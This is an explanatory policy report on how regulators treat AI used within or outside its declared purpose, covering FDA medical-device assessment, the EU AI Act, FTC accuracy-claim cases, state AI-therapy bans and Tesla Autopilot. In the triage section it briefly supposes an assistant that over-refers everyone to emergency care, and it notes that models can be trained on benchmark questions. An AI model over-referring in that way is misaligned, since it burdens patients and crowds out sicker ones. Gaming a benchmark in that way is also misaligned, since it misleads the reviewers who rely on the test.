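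The 2024 law note argues that the FDA had not considered off-label use of AI devices in any capacity. This overlooks the stroke letter, but the note is right that the agency has relied mostly on nonbinding guidance. The note proposes binding FDA rules, cooperation with the Federal Trade Commission, and state and private regulation to fill the gaps. States license doctors and can regulate medical practice more directly than the FDA.

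The FDA's January guidance moved towards lighter regulation, so broad new restrictions from the agency look unlikely in the near term. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that the commissioner also announced work on a new regulatory framework for AI. A modest rule would suit either approach. It could require makers to build in a check of the patient's age, the type of scan and anything else on the label that a computer can verify, and to show a warning when a case falls outside the label. The clinician could override the warning and record a reason. Off-label use would once again be a deliberate choice by the clinician, and the records, sorted by software version, would help other hospitals judge whether that choice was a good one.

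## Could regulators test competence as they do for doctors?

The maker of a medical chatbot cannot test it on everything patients might type. One possible solution is to test the chatbot somewhat as doctors are tested. The idea comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out these ideas.

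Makers of ordinary medical software test it on a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) that the FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative AI, which produces new text or images, because its range of inputs and outputs may be too large. No exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet either, so medical educators combine exams with supervised practice. Some experts would take the comparison further, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes a proposal to treat generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device".

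The FDA's version is narrower. Makers would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, rather than the language model alone, and the intended use would determine the tests. Passing would show competence within the declared domain, but the maker would still have to declare that domain. The same model would need new tests if it were used in a different product.

### Placing a product on the risk grid

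Suppose a company sells a triage assistant for adults to use at home. The assistant runs on another company's language model. The patient types in symptoms, and the assistant asks questions, then recommends home care, a routine appointment, same-day care or the emergency department.

The FDA would first consider what the assistant does and how harmful a wrong answer would be. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FDA's grid, which has these two factors as its axes. The first axis has four positions: giving information, directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second runs from limited to severe consequences.

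Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk. A product that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

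The triage assistant only gives advice, but the advice directs action, and a mistake about chest pain could be fatal. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its position on the grid. Avoiding words such as "should" would not lower it either, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's account. The FDA is also considering the harm from too much caution. An assistant that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency, but it would cause needless anxiety and crowd out sicker patients.

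The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants objective criteria for placing products on them. It fears that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could lead to much heavier requirements, so makers would design around the categories instead of the risks. It also argues that a product is not riskier simply because patients use it. This argument is persuasive for an app that prepares questions for a later appointment, because a doctor will see the patient before anything happens. It is much less persuasive for the triage assistant, because users may act on its advice at once.

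Even a maker that knows where its device falls on the grid would not know what evidence it needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how much testing each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

### What the exam would cover

The first stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would test the product without using it in patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements in the FDA's outline, and the table gives an invented test of the triage assistant for each.

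| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | A patient first mentions chest pain in the fifth message |
| Staying within scope | A parent asks about a feverish baby |
| Admitting uncertainty | Medical guidelines disagree about the symptoms |
| Clinical knowledge | A pregnant patient takes a drug that affects the advice |
| Gathering information | A patient complains only of "feeling dizzy" |
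| Working with numbers | A patient enters an impossible temperature |
| Communication | A poor reader has to work out how urgent the problem is |
| Reliability | Ten patients describe the same symptoms in different words |
| Performance across groups | Patients write in different dialects |
| Carrying out tasks in several steps | None, unless the assistant also books care |

Because the company declared the assistant for adults, the right response to the question about the feverish baby is to send the parent elsewhere. The exam would not measure competence the company hadn't claimed, such as whether the assistant could have given good advice about the baby. But the assistant would lose marks for turning away adults with ordinary complaints, much as models did in Lei and colleagues' test of scope adherence.

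The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use. The two approaches may differ little in practice, since the FDA's tests would also follow the intended use. But the name could still mislead a hospital into assuming that a product that passed a competency assessment is good at tasks nobody tested. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on an FDA law blog, Lenz (2026) considers the two stages of testing essentially the same as the verification and validation that device makers already do, and doubts that new terms will make them clearer.

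### Can a finite exam cover open-ended questions?

No exam could include every possible conversation between a patient and the assistant. If the assistant asks ten questions and each has three possible answers, there are already 59,049 possible conversations, before counting the different ways patients express themselves.

A test does not have to cover every possible conversation, however many there are. If a model caught all 300 emergencies in a test, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 1%. But the 300 must be a fair sample of the emergencies that patients will bring. Before release, the company can only guess what patients will type, and a rare emergency may not appear in the sample.

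*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on imaging software from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, makes the related criticism that certification provides little information about how reliable the software will be for an individual patient. The institute suggests comparing each patient's image with those used to train and test the software, and warning the doctor if it is an outlier. A similar check could flag unusual conversations with the triage assistant. However, it could miss a conversation that closely resembles those in the exam but contains one detail, such as a recent operation, that changes the right advice.

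A harder objection is that passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually spent years among patients, and examiners can assume many ordinary abilities without testing them. They cannot assume these abilities in a language model, which may also have seen the questions during training. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists this contamination as a problem with public benchmarks. Bean and colleagues' trial also showed that a model's exam scores are poor evidence of how well it helps its users.

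Keeping the questions secret would help prevent models from being trained on them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering independent bodies that could maintain test sets and conduct parts of the assessment. A shared exam would let reviewers compare products, but it would give makers more reason to train their products for it.

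Somebody also has to mark the answers. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) discusses the trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale in choosing between benchmarks, human evaluators and evaluation by another model. The FDA's outline calls for any marker, even a language model, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Innolitics takes this to mean that a language model may do the marking if clinicians check a sample. The check is essential because a language model can be far too lenient, as the one in Harada and colleagues' study was.

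### Testing the product in practice

The second stage, clinical confirmation, is meant to find problems that an exam misses. The FDA describes five methods. For example, the triage company could run its assistant on records of past calls to a nurse helpline, or run it silently during live calls, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. But the nurse chooses the questions in both cases, so the company would learn little about how well the assistant asks its own.

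Trained actors could hold full conversations with the assistant, and clinicians could judge how it handles real cases. The most demanding method is a prospective study, which follows patients as they use the product and may assign them to it at random. According to Innolitics, the FDA does not expect every product to need one.

The triage assistant probably should be studied with real patients, because its benefit depends on whether a worried person mentions the important symptom and then follows the advice. Trained actors may describe symptoms more clearly than patients do, just as the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study did better than real people. A program that drafts text for a specialist to check needs such a study less, since the specialist can correct the draft.

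### How good is good enough?

For many products, the FDA suggests comparing performance with either the consensus of an expert panel or "a median clinician in practice", as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported. A panel can define the right answer for each case, but few doctors would match it every time. A median clinician is an easier standard and closer to the care patients actually get.

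Either comparison can be misleading if it uses a single average. In an invented example, a panel has agreed on the right advice for 2,000 test cases, and the company compares its assistant with a median clinician.

| Right advice given | Emergencies (200) | Other cases (1,800) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median clinician | 190 (95%) | 1,440 (80%) | 1,630 (81.5%) |
| Triage assistant | 176 (88%) | 1,620 (90%) | 1,796 (89.8%) |

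The assistant is better overall but misses 24 emergencies, while the clinician misses 10. A sensible standard would set separate limits for missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. Lenz complains that the FDA does not explain how makers should set these limits, and thinks this question should come before any discussion of test methods.

The choice of clinician for comparison also matters, because a heart specialist would set a higher standard for chest pain than a general practitioner. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that, if clinicians will use a product, the FDA might assess the clinician and the product as a team. But a patient at night may be choosing between the assistant and a search engine. Comparing patients who use the assistant with patients who don't would show whether it helps, though an assistant could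 pass that test and still be too dangerous to sell.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most controversial idea is to accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before it is sold, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring list three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance as patients or the software change.

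Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it sells help with this kind of testing, but its point about versions is sound.

But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have encountered it. Suppose the triage assistant handles 2,000 emergencies a year. If the company had tested it on 300 emergencies without a miss, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1%, which is 20 missed emergencies a year. With only 60 test cases and no misses, the bound would be 5%, or 100 a year.

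If the true rate were 5%, the assistant would miss about eight emergencies a month. Clinicians who reviewed 500 random conversations a month would find one of these misses every two months on average. By then, about 17 patients would have received dangerous advice, and the reviewers could not tell from a single miss whether the rate was 1% or 5%. They could find misses faster by reviewing every conversation that mentions chest pain, or by checking whether patients the assistant told to stay at home later went to hospital. The exchange makes more sense for advice about poison ivy, where a few months of mistakes would do little damage.

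Some evidence suggests that testing before sale matters. Paragon cites a study in which AI devices without clinical validation had more recalls per device than those with it. Makers that validate their products may be more careful in other ways, so validation alone may not explain the difference.

The promised monitoring might also be weak. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation, AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements and said existing quality rules were adequate. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and warned that rural and safety-net hospitals (those serving many poor patients) lacked resources. If the FDA required less evidence before sale and then gave in to objections to monitoring, patients would lose both protections.

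The FDA has suggested a similar exchange for other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to follow through. A pilot called TEMPO now partly makes that exchange. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can collect real-world data while exempt from having to get authorisation before sale. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

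### The model inside the product

The triage company may know little about the language model it uses, and the model's developer may update it without asking. The FDA therefore suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer would describe the model to the agency. The file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, and a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, the triage company could cite the file in its own application without seeing the contents.

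The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the company would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. After a model update, the company could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the results. The FDA can already approve some changes in advance, but Hall Render notes that makers may struggle to specify changes to generative AI precisely enough.

Developers may see little reason to take part, though Innolitics thinks the file could help them win customers who need FDA clearance. Hospitals would benefit less directly, because only the FDA would see the file's contents. Hospitals are also about to lose the information that the US disclosure rule for predictive tools gave them.

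### The comments and the FDA's next step

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The AMA has called for oversight based on risk.

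Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion between regulators. The doctor comparison makes such confusion more likely, because an AI system that diagnosed and prescribed by itself would seem to fall under both the FDA and the states that license doctors.

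Other critics think the FDA's scope is too narrow. The exam would apply only to medical devices, so a general chatbot whose maker declares no medical purpose might never take it, even if many people asked it about their symptoms. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. A demanding exam could even encourage makers not to declare a medical purpose. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the outlet that many companies were already keeping to administrative and other uses outside device rules until the FDA clarified what it would require.

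In September, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the comments would inform future guidance, but the FDA has not announced a draft or a date. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. After the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, it took two years to produce an action plan and several more to produce the main guidance, though it set precedents in the meantime by authorising individual devices.

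The spokesperson also said that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions. Innolitics says a language model conducts UpDoc's conversations, but a fixed protocol determines the medical action. The triage company could copy this design by having the model collect the symptoms and fixed rules set the level of urgency. It could then test the rules exhaustively, and would need the open-ended exam mainly to check whether the model had understood the patient.

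## How do general AI laws and consumer law treat use outside the declared purpose?

More general laws govern AI programs that are not medical devices, such as those that rank job applicants or detect AI-written text. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. US consumer law requires companies to have evidence for what they claim about their products. Some US states have also banned particular uses, including therapy by chatbot.

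### Purpose and misuse in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market, usually its developer, the "provider".

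The *EU AI Act*, as reproduced in AGORA, defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense can be well-meant and produce good results. For example, a recruiter misuses a program sold for ranking applicants for sales jobs if they use it to rank nurses, however good the ranking is.

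The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so how well the program ranks nurses does not legally count as performance. The Act has no term for how well a system does tasks outside its intended purpose.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, control any that remain, and inform deployers about them. The maker of the sales program might have it reject job descriptions for non-sales roles and warn in the instructions that nobody has tested it on nurses. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information.

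Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. Such a threshold resembles the success threshold t in the definition of the competence boundary, except that the provider chooses a value appropriate to the intended purpose. The tests must show that the system performs consistently for that purpose. The provider has to consider what could go wrong if someone uses the program to rank nurses, but it does not have to measure how accurate the rankings would be.

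Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions to state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A buyer would learn more from such instructions than from most of the radiology statements that van Leeuwen and colleagues collected. However, providers have to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so an average could hide poor performance for one group.

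artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* also requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the instructions. If the instructions limited a program to sales jobs, an employer that ranked nurses with it would be breaking this rule, however good the results were. US device law, by contrast, lets doctors depart from the label.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A type of system lawfully on the market before the rules apply can generally stay on sale without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to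 launch hiring tools before December 2027, although a company that builds on a language model may find it hard to avoid significant design changes for long.

### Turning a chatbot into a hiring tool

Suppose a small software firm instructs a general chatbot to score CVs from 0 to 100 and sells it to employers as a screening tool. The tool analyses and filters job applications and evaluates candidates, and Annex III lists both uses.

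Article 6 exempts some systems that have a listed purpose but pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for companies, shows how this applies to recruitment software.

| What the system is for | Classification |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants and naming the top five | High-risk |
| Searching professional sites for people who meet a recruiter's criteria | High-risk |
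| Organising the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt |
| Helping a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy | Outside the list |

One chatbot could probably do all five jobs. Its classification depends on the job and the likely effect on applicants, not on how well it does the job, so a very accurate ranking tool is still high-risk.

The firm cannot avoid this by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that a provider cannot get an exemption simply by requiring it. Systems on the list that profile people can never be exempt, and scoring applicants from their personal data would probably count as profiling.

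Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, even if somebody else developed the system. The firm must therefore manage the risks, test the tool, write its instructions and monitor it after sale. If the firm had built the tool from a bare model instead of a finished chatbot, it would have been the provider from the start, because it would have developed the system itself.

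The firm may not know enough about the chatbot to do all this. The 2026 amendments therefore require the original provider to supply documentation, tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. But the original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, if the chatbot's developer has ruled out high-risk uses, this rule does not oblige it to tell the firm even if it knows that the chatbot often gives the same CV different scores on different days. A sensible firm would choose a chatbot whose developer permits the use and will help with it, but a less careful firm might go ahead without the information.

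### When an employee does it informally

Suppose instead that an HR employee pastes 40 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. This may put the applicants at greater risk than the firm's product would, because nobody has tested the prompt or told the employee how often such rankings are wrong.

Whether the employer becomes a provider depends on whether it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. On a literal reading it has not, because the Act defines that purpose by what the provider intends and publishes, and a prompt changes neither. The employee's request would then be foreseeable misuse. But Article 9 requires only providers of high-risk systems to manage such misuse, so nobody has that duty if the chatbot is not high-risk.

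The other reading is that an employer gives the chatbot a new purpose by using it to screen applicants. Article 25 supports this because it lists deployers among those who can change a system's purpose, and a deployer may be able to do so only through how it uses the system. This reading seems right where managers tell staff to screen CVs with the chatbot or circulate a prompt for it, but too harsh where one employee does it once against company policy.

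The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples, which may settle the question. Applicants already have other protection because EU equality law covers access to employment.

### Can a provider exclude high-risk uses in its terms?

The answer for the employee's chatbot also depends on how its provider describes it. Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

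| How the developer presents the chatbot | Status of CV screening under the draft | Who has high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| For almost any task, with no consistent exclusions | Intended purpose | Developer as provider, employer as deployer |
| Excluded in the terms but promoted in advertising | Intended purpose | Developer as provider, employer as deployer |
| Clearly excluded in all materials | Outside the purpose | Employer, if it has changed the purpose; otherwise possibly nobody |

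The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar. Many providers mention recruitment or other uses related to Annex III in their marketing, so they could not avoid the classification just by excluding those uses in their terms.

Providers can counter that designing a system for a high-risk purpose is different from merely not preventing that use. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance draws this distinction in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, but accepts that the argument fails if the provider's own documents refer to high-risk uses. The Act's wording gives the argument some support, because an intended purpose is one that the provider has specified. The draft also blurs the line between purpose and misuse. If a use counts as intended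 partly because it is foreseeable, fewer uses count as foreseeable misuse.

Even so, the Commission's position is reasonable for a chatbot that its developer sells for office work in general. Choosing whom to interview is office work, so the developer's claim covers it. Few developers have had a reason to declare a narrower domain until now, and the draft would give them one.

Its weakness is that it asks providers to describe their limits but not to enforce them. A developer could add the same list of exclusions to every document while its chatbot still ranked CVs for anyone who asked. A regulator could test for this by sending the chatbot a few hundred CVs to rank and counting how often it declined.

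The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed in July, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

EU legislators no longer rely on the declared purpose for one kind of harm. The 2026 amendments prohibit systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to generate such images. Unless the provider has reasonable safeguards, it also covers any system from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes. Excluding this use in the terms would not be enough if the system still produced the images on request.

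### Accuracy figures as claims that need evidence

US consumer law has no general category of high-risk AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and it used this power against Workado over an accuracy figure.

Workado sold a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company lacked reliable evidence for this claim. The model classified only academic writing accurately, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing content. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that Workado also advertised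 the model as trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, while the complaint alleged that it was trained on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT.

This is a simple case of overclaiming. The detector may have worked well on academic abstracts, and an advertisement limited to them might have been accurate. The FTC alleged that the model could not reach 98% "for its intended purpose", which the agency seems to have inferred partly from what customers submitted.

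In the FTC's analysis, the 53% figure is the share of AI-written text that the detector correctly identified, so it missed nearly half. The figure does not measure how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing, which would matter more to a freelance journalist whose client used it.

Workado could have discovered the problem very cheaply. If a detector misses 47% of AI-written blog posts, the chance that it catches ten out of ten is

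0.53^10 ≈ 0.2%

Ten posts would therefore almost certainly have exposed the fault. To support the 98% claim, the company would have needed about 150 posts without a mistake, which by the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the error rate at 2%. It would have needed about 150 more for each other kind of text it wanted to advertise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved the final order 3–0. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of an AI detector unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The FTC's description of the order mentions no fine. Workado can apparently keep selling the same detector if it makes no unsupported claims about it.

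States can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting that rate would have required checking about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and finding no severe errors. The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The settlement required Pieces to explain how it calculated any such figure it advertised. It also had to tell customers the product's intended purpose, known limitations and known misuses, which make up much of a good model card.

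In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas do not mean that the FTC has found that either company broke the law. But if it treats a developer's statements about safety the way it treated Workado's 98% claim, the developer will need test results to support them.

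A company can lower its risk of such a case by making vaguer claims. It is hard to prove that an assistant is unsuitable for "strategic planning", but anyone with a few hundred texts can check a claim of 98% accuracy. The AI Act pushes providers of high-risk systems to be more specific, because it requires them to publish an accuracy figure. Consumer law is also weaker against uses that a company never mentioned. If Workado had advertised its detector only for academic abstracts and a publisher had tried it on blog posts, the FTC would have had no false claim to prosecute.

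### State bans on AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada both passed their bans in 2025 but wrote them differently.

Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI that is programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from claiming that their AI can provide such care. The ban on claims works like a rule on advertising.

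Under a ban like Illinois's, a chatbot could not practise therapy alone even if it had done better than human therapists in a large trial. Limbic's AI voice agent, now in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, could face this problem in a state with a strict ban.

One argument for a ban is that a chatbot's competence in therapy is very hard to establish. The worst outcomes, such as suicide, are rare and may come months after a conversation. To put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 users on the rate of serious harm, a company would have to follow about 3,000 users and find none. If it did find harm, it would need a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot had caused it. Meanwhile, people who may be in no state to judge the chatbot's advice would already be using it.

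The main argument against banning therapy chatbots is that a ban may remove the wrong products. A company that declares its chatbot to be a therapist gives regulators a purpose to test it against. General chatbots declare no such purpose, yet many people use them for emotional support. Illinois also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. If people who lose a therapy product take the same problems to a general assistant, the ban will have moved them from declared use to off-label use. Whether that protects them depends on which product handles a crisis better, and a state could test that before legislating.

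### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado also passed a general AI law in 2024, which was closer to the EU's. It covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of these systems. They also had to give deployers a statement of foreseeable uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses.

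Colorado's 2024 law was narrower than the AI Act in that its duty of care concerned discrimination, so a hiring tool that ranked applicants from every group equally badly might not have breached it. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how a state can regulate by purpose than of what companies in Colorado must do today.

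### Regulating the purpose, policing the claim or banning the use

The three approaches differ most in how they treat a system that is good at something its maker never declared.

| Situation | Regulate the purpose (AI Act) | Police the claim (FTC) | Ban the use (state therapy laws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use, done badly | Provider must test and publish accuracy, if the use is high-risk | Illegal if the claim is misleading or lacks evidence | Illegal if the use is on the banned list |
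| Undeclared use, done well | Deployer must follow the instructions or take on the provider's duties | Usually no claim to challenge | Illegal if the use is on the banned list |
| Undeclared use, done badly | Provider must plan for it if foreseeable and the system is high-risk | Hard to reach unless the marketing implied the use | Illegal if the use is on the banned list |

Policing claims burdens honest companies least, because it requires no approval before sale and modest claims need only modest evidence. It works best where outsiders can check the result, as they could with Workado. It would do little for a rejected job applicant, who never saw the advertisement and may not know that the employer used AI.

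Regulating the purpose protects that applicant better, because the duties exist whether or not anybody complains. It also leaves a lawful way to use abilities the provider hasn't claimed. A firm that finds a general chatbot to be good at screening CVs can take on the provider's duties, test it and declare the new use. But this is a great deal of work for the firm, and the Commission has yet to resolve the uncertainty about informal use.

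A ban is the easiest rule to understand and can take effect before anyone has agreed on a test. It makes most sense where the objection would remain even if the system worked perfectly, as with intimate images made without consent. The objection to AI therapy is at least partly about competence, which could change with the next model. A state could therefore exempt any product that had matched human therapists in an independent trial, but only for the version tested and the kinds of patient who took part.

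## What does automated driving show about enforcing a declared domain?

Carmakers, like chatbot developers, can state a limit on use without enforcing it. Tesla told drivers in its manual which roads its Autopilot system was for, but drivers could still use it on others. US agencies have been investigating Autopilot crashes since 2016.

### How engineers write a domain for a car

Engineers call the declared domain of a driving system its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes SAE International, an engineering standards body, which defines the term as the operating conditions in which a driving system, or one feature of it, is designed to function. The conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Another standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated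 driving systems*, sets a common format for writing these conditions down.

The table gives an invented specification for a motorway system, based partly on a sample in Standardland's *ODD*.

| Condition | Limit | How the car could check |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorways that traffic joins and leaves only by ramps | Satellite position and a map |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph | Speedometer |
| Weather | Dry, without fog | Cameras and a rain sensor |
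| Light | Daylight | Clock and light sensor |
| Road condition | Clear lane markings, no roadworks | Cameras |

Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should drive safely within its declared conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control back to a driver. If the maker cannot demonstrate enough safety within those conditions, it may have to narrow them until the system is competent throughout.

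SAE also grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 5, the system can drive anywhere. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering within a lane, and Tesla describes it as Level 2.

### A limit that was only in the manual

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The report distinguishes "hard constraints", which the car imposed, from "soft constraints",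 which only cautioned the driver.

| Condition | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Driver wears a seat belt | Refused to start Autopilot without it |
| Speed limit unknown | Capped the cruise speed at 45 mph |
| Hands on the wheel at all times | Above 45 mph, gave a first warning after one to five minutes without hands |
| Only on highways with entry and exit ramps | Nothing |

The highway near Williston had junctions where traffic could cross, so the manual excluded it. Level 2 systems of the time could not reliably detect crossing vehicles. Yet the car's software classed the highway as a "preferred" road and would have allowed Autopilot to cruise there at up to 90 mph.

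Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings, and each time he could restart the warning sequence by touching the wheel. For almost 29 minutes, he had the cruise speed set to 70 mph on a two-lane road that was also outside the declared domain.

A system that needs supervision can be dangerous when it works well outside its declared domain, because long periods of good performance make people complacent. Suppose Autopilot met something it could not handle on one in 200 trips outside that domain. A driver who made two such trips a day would go more than three months, on average, before seeing it fail.

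The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and ignore the manufacturer's guidance. It recommended that six manufacturers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a way to verify that they had done so.

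### Should the car or the driver decide?

Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2021) rated the other five makers' responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable. It noted another fatal crash under very similar circumstances in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. In October 2021, the board's chair was still pressing Tesla to act (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

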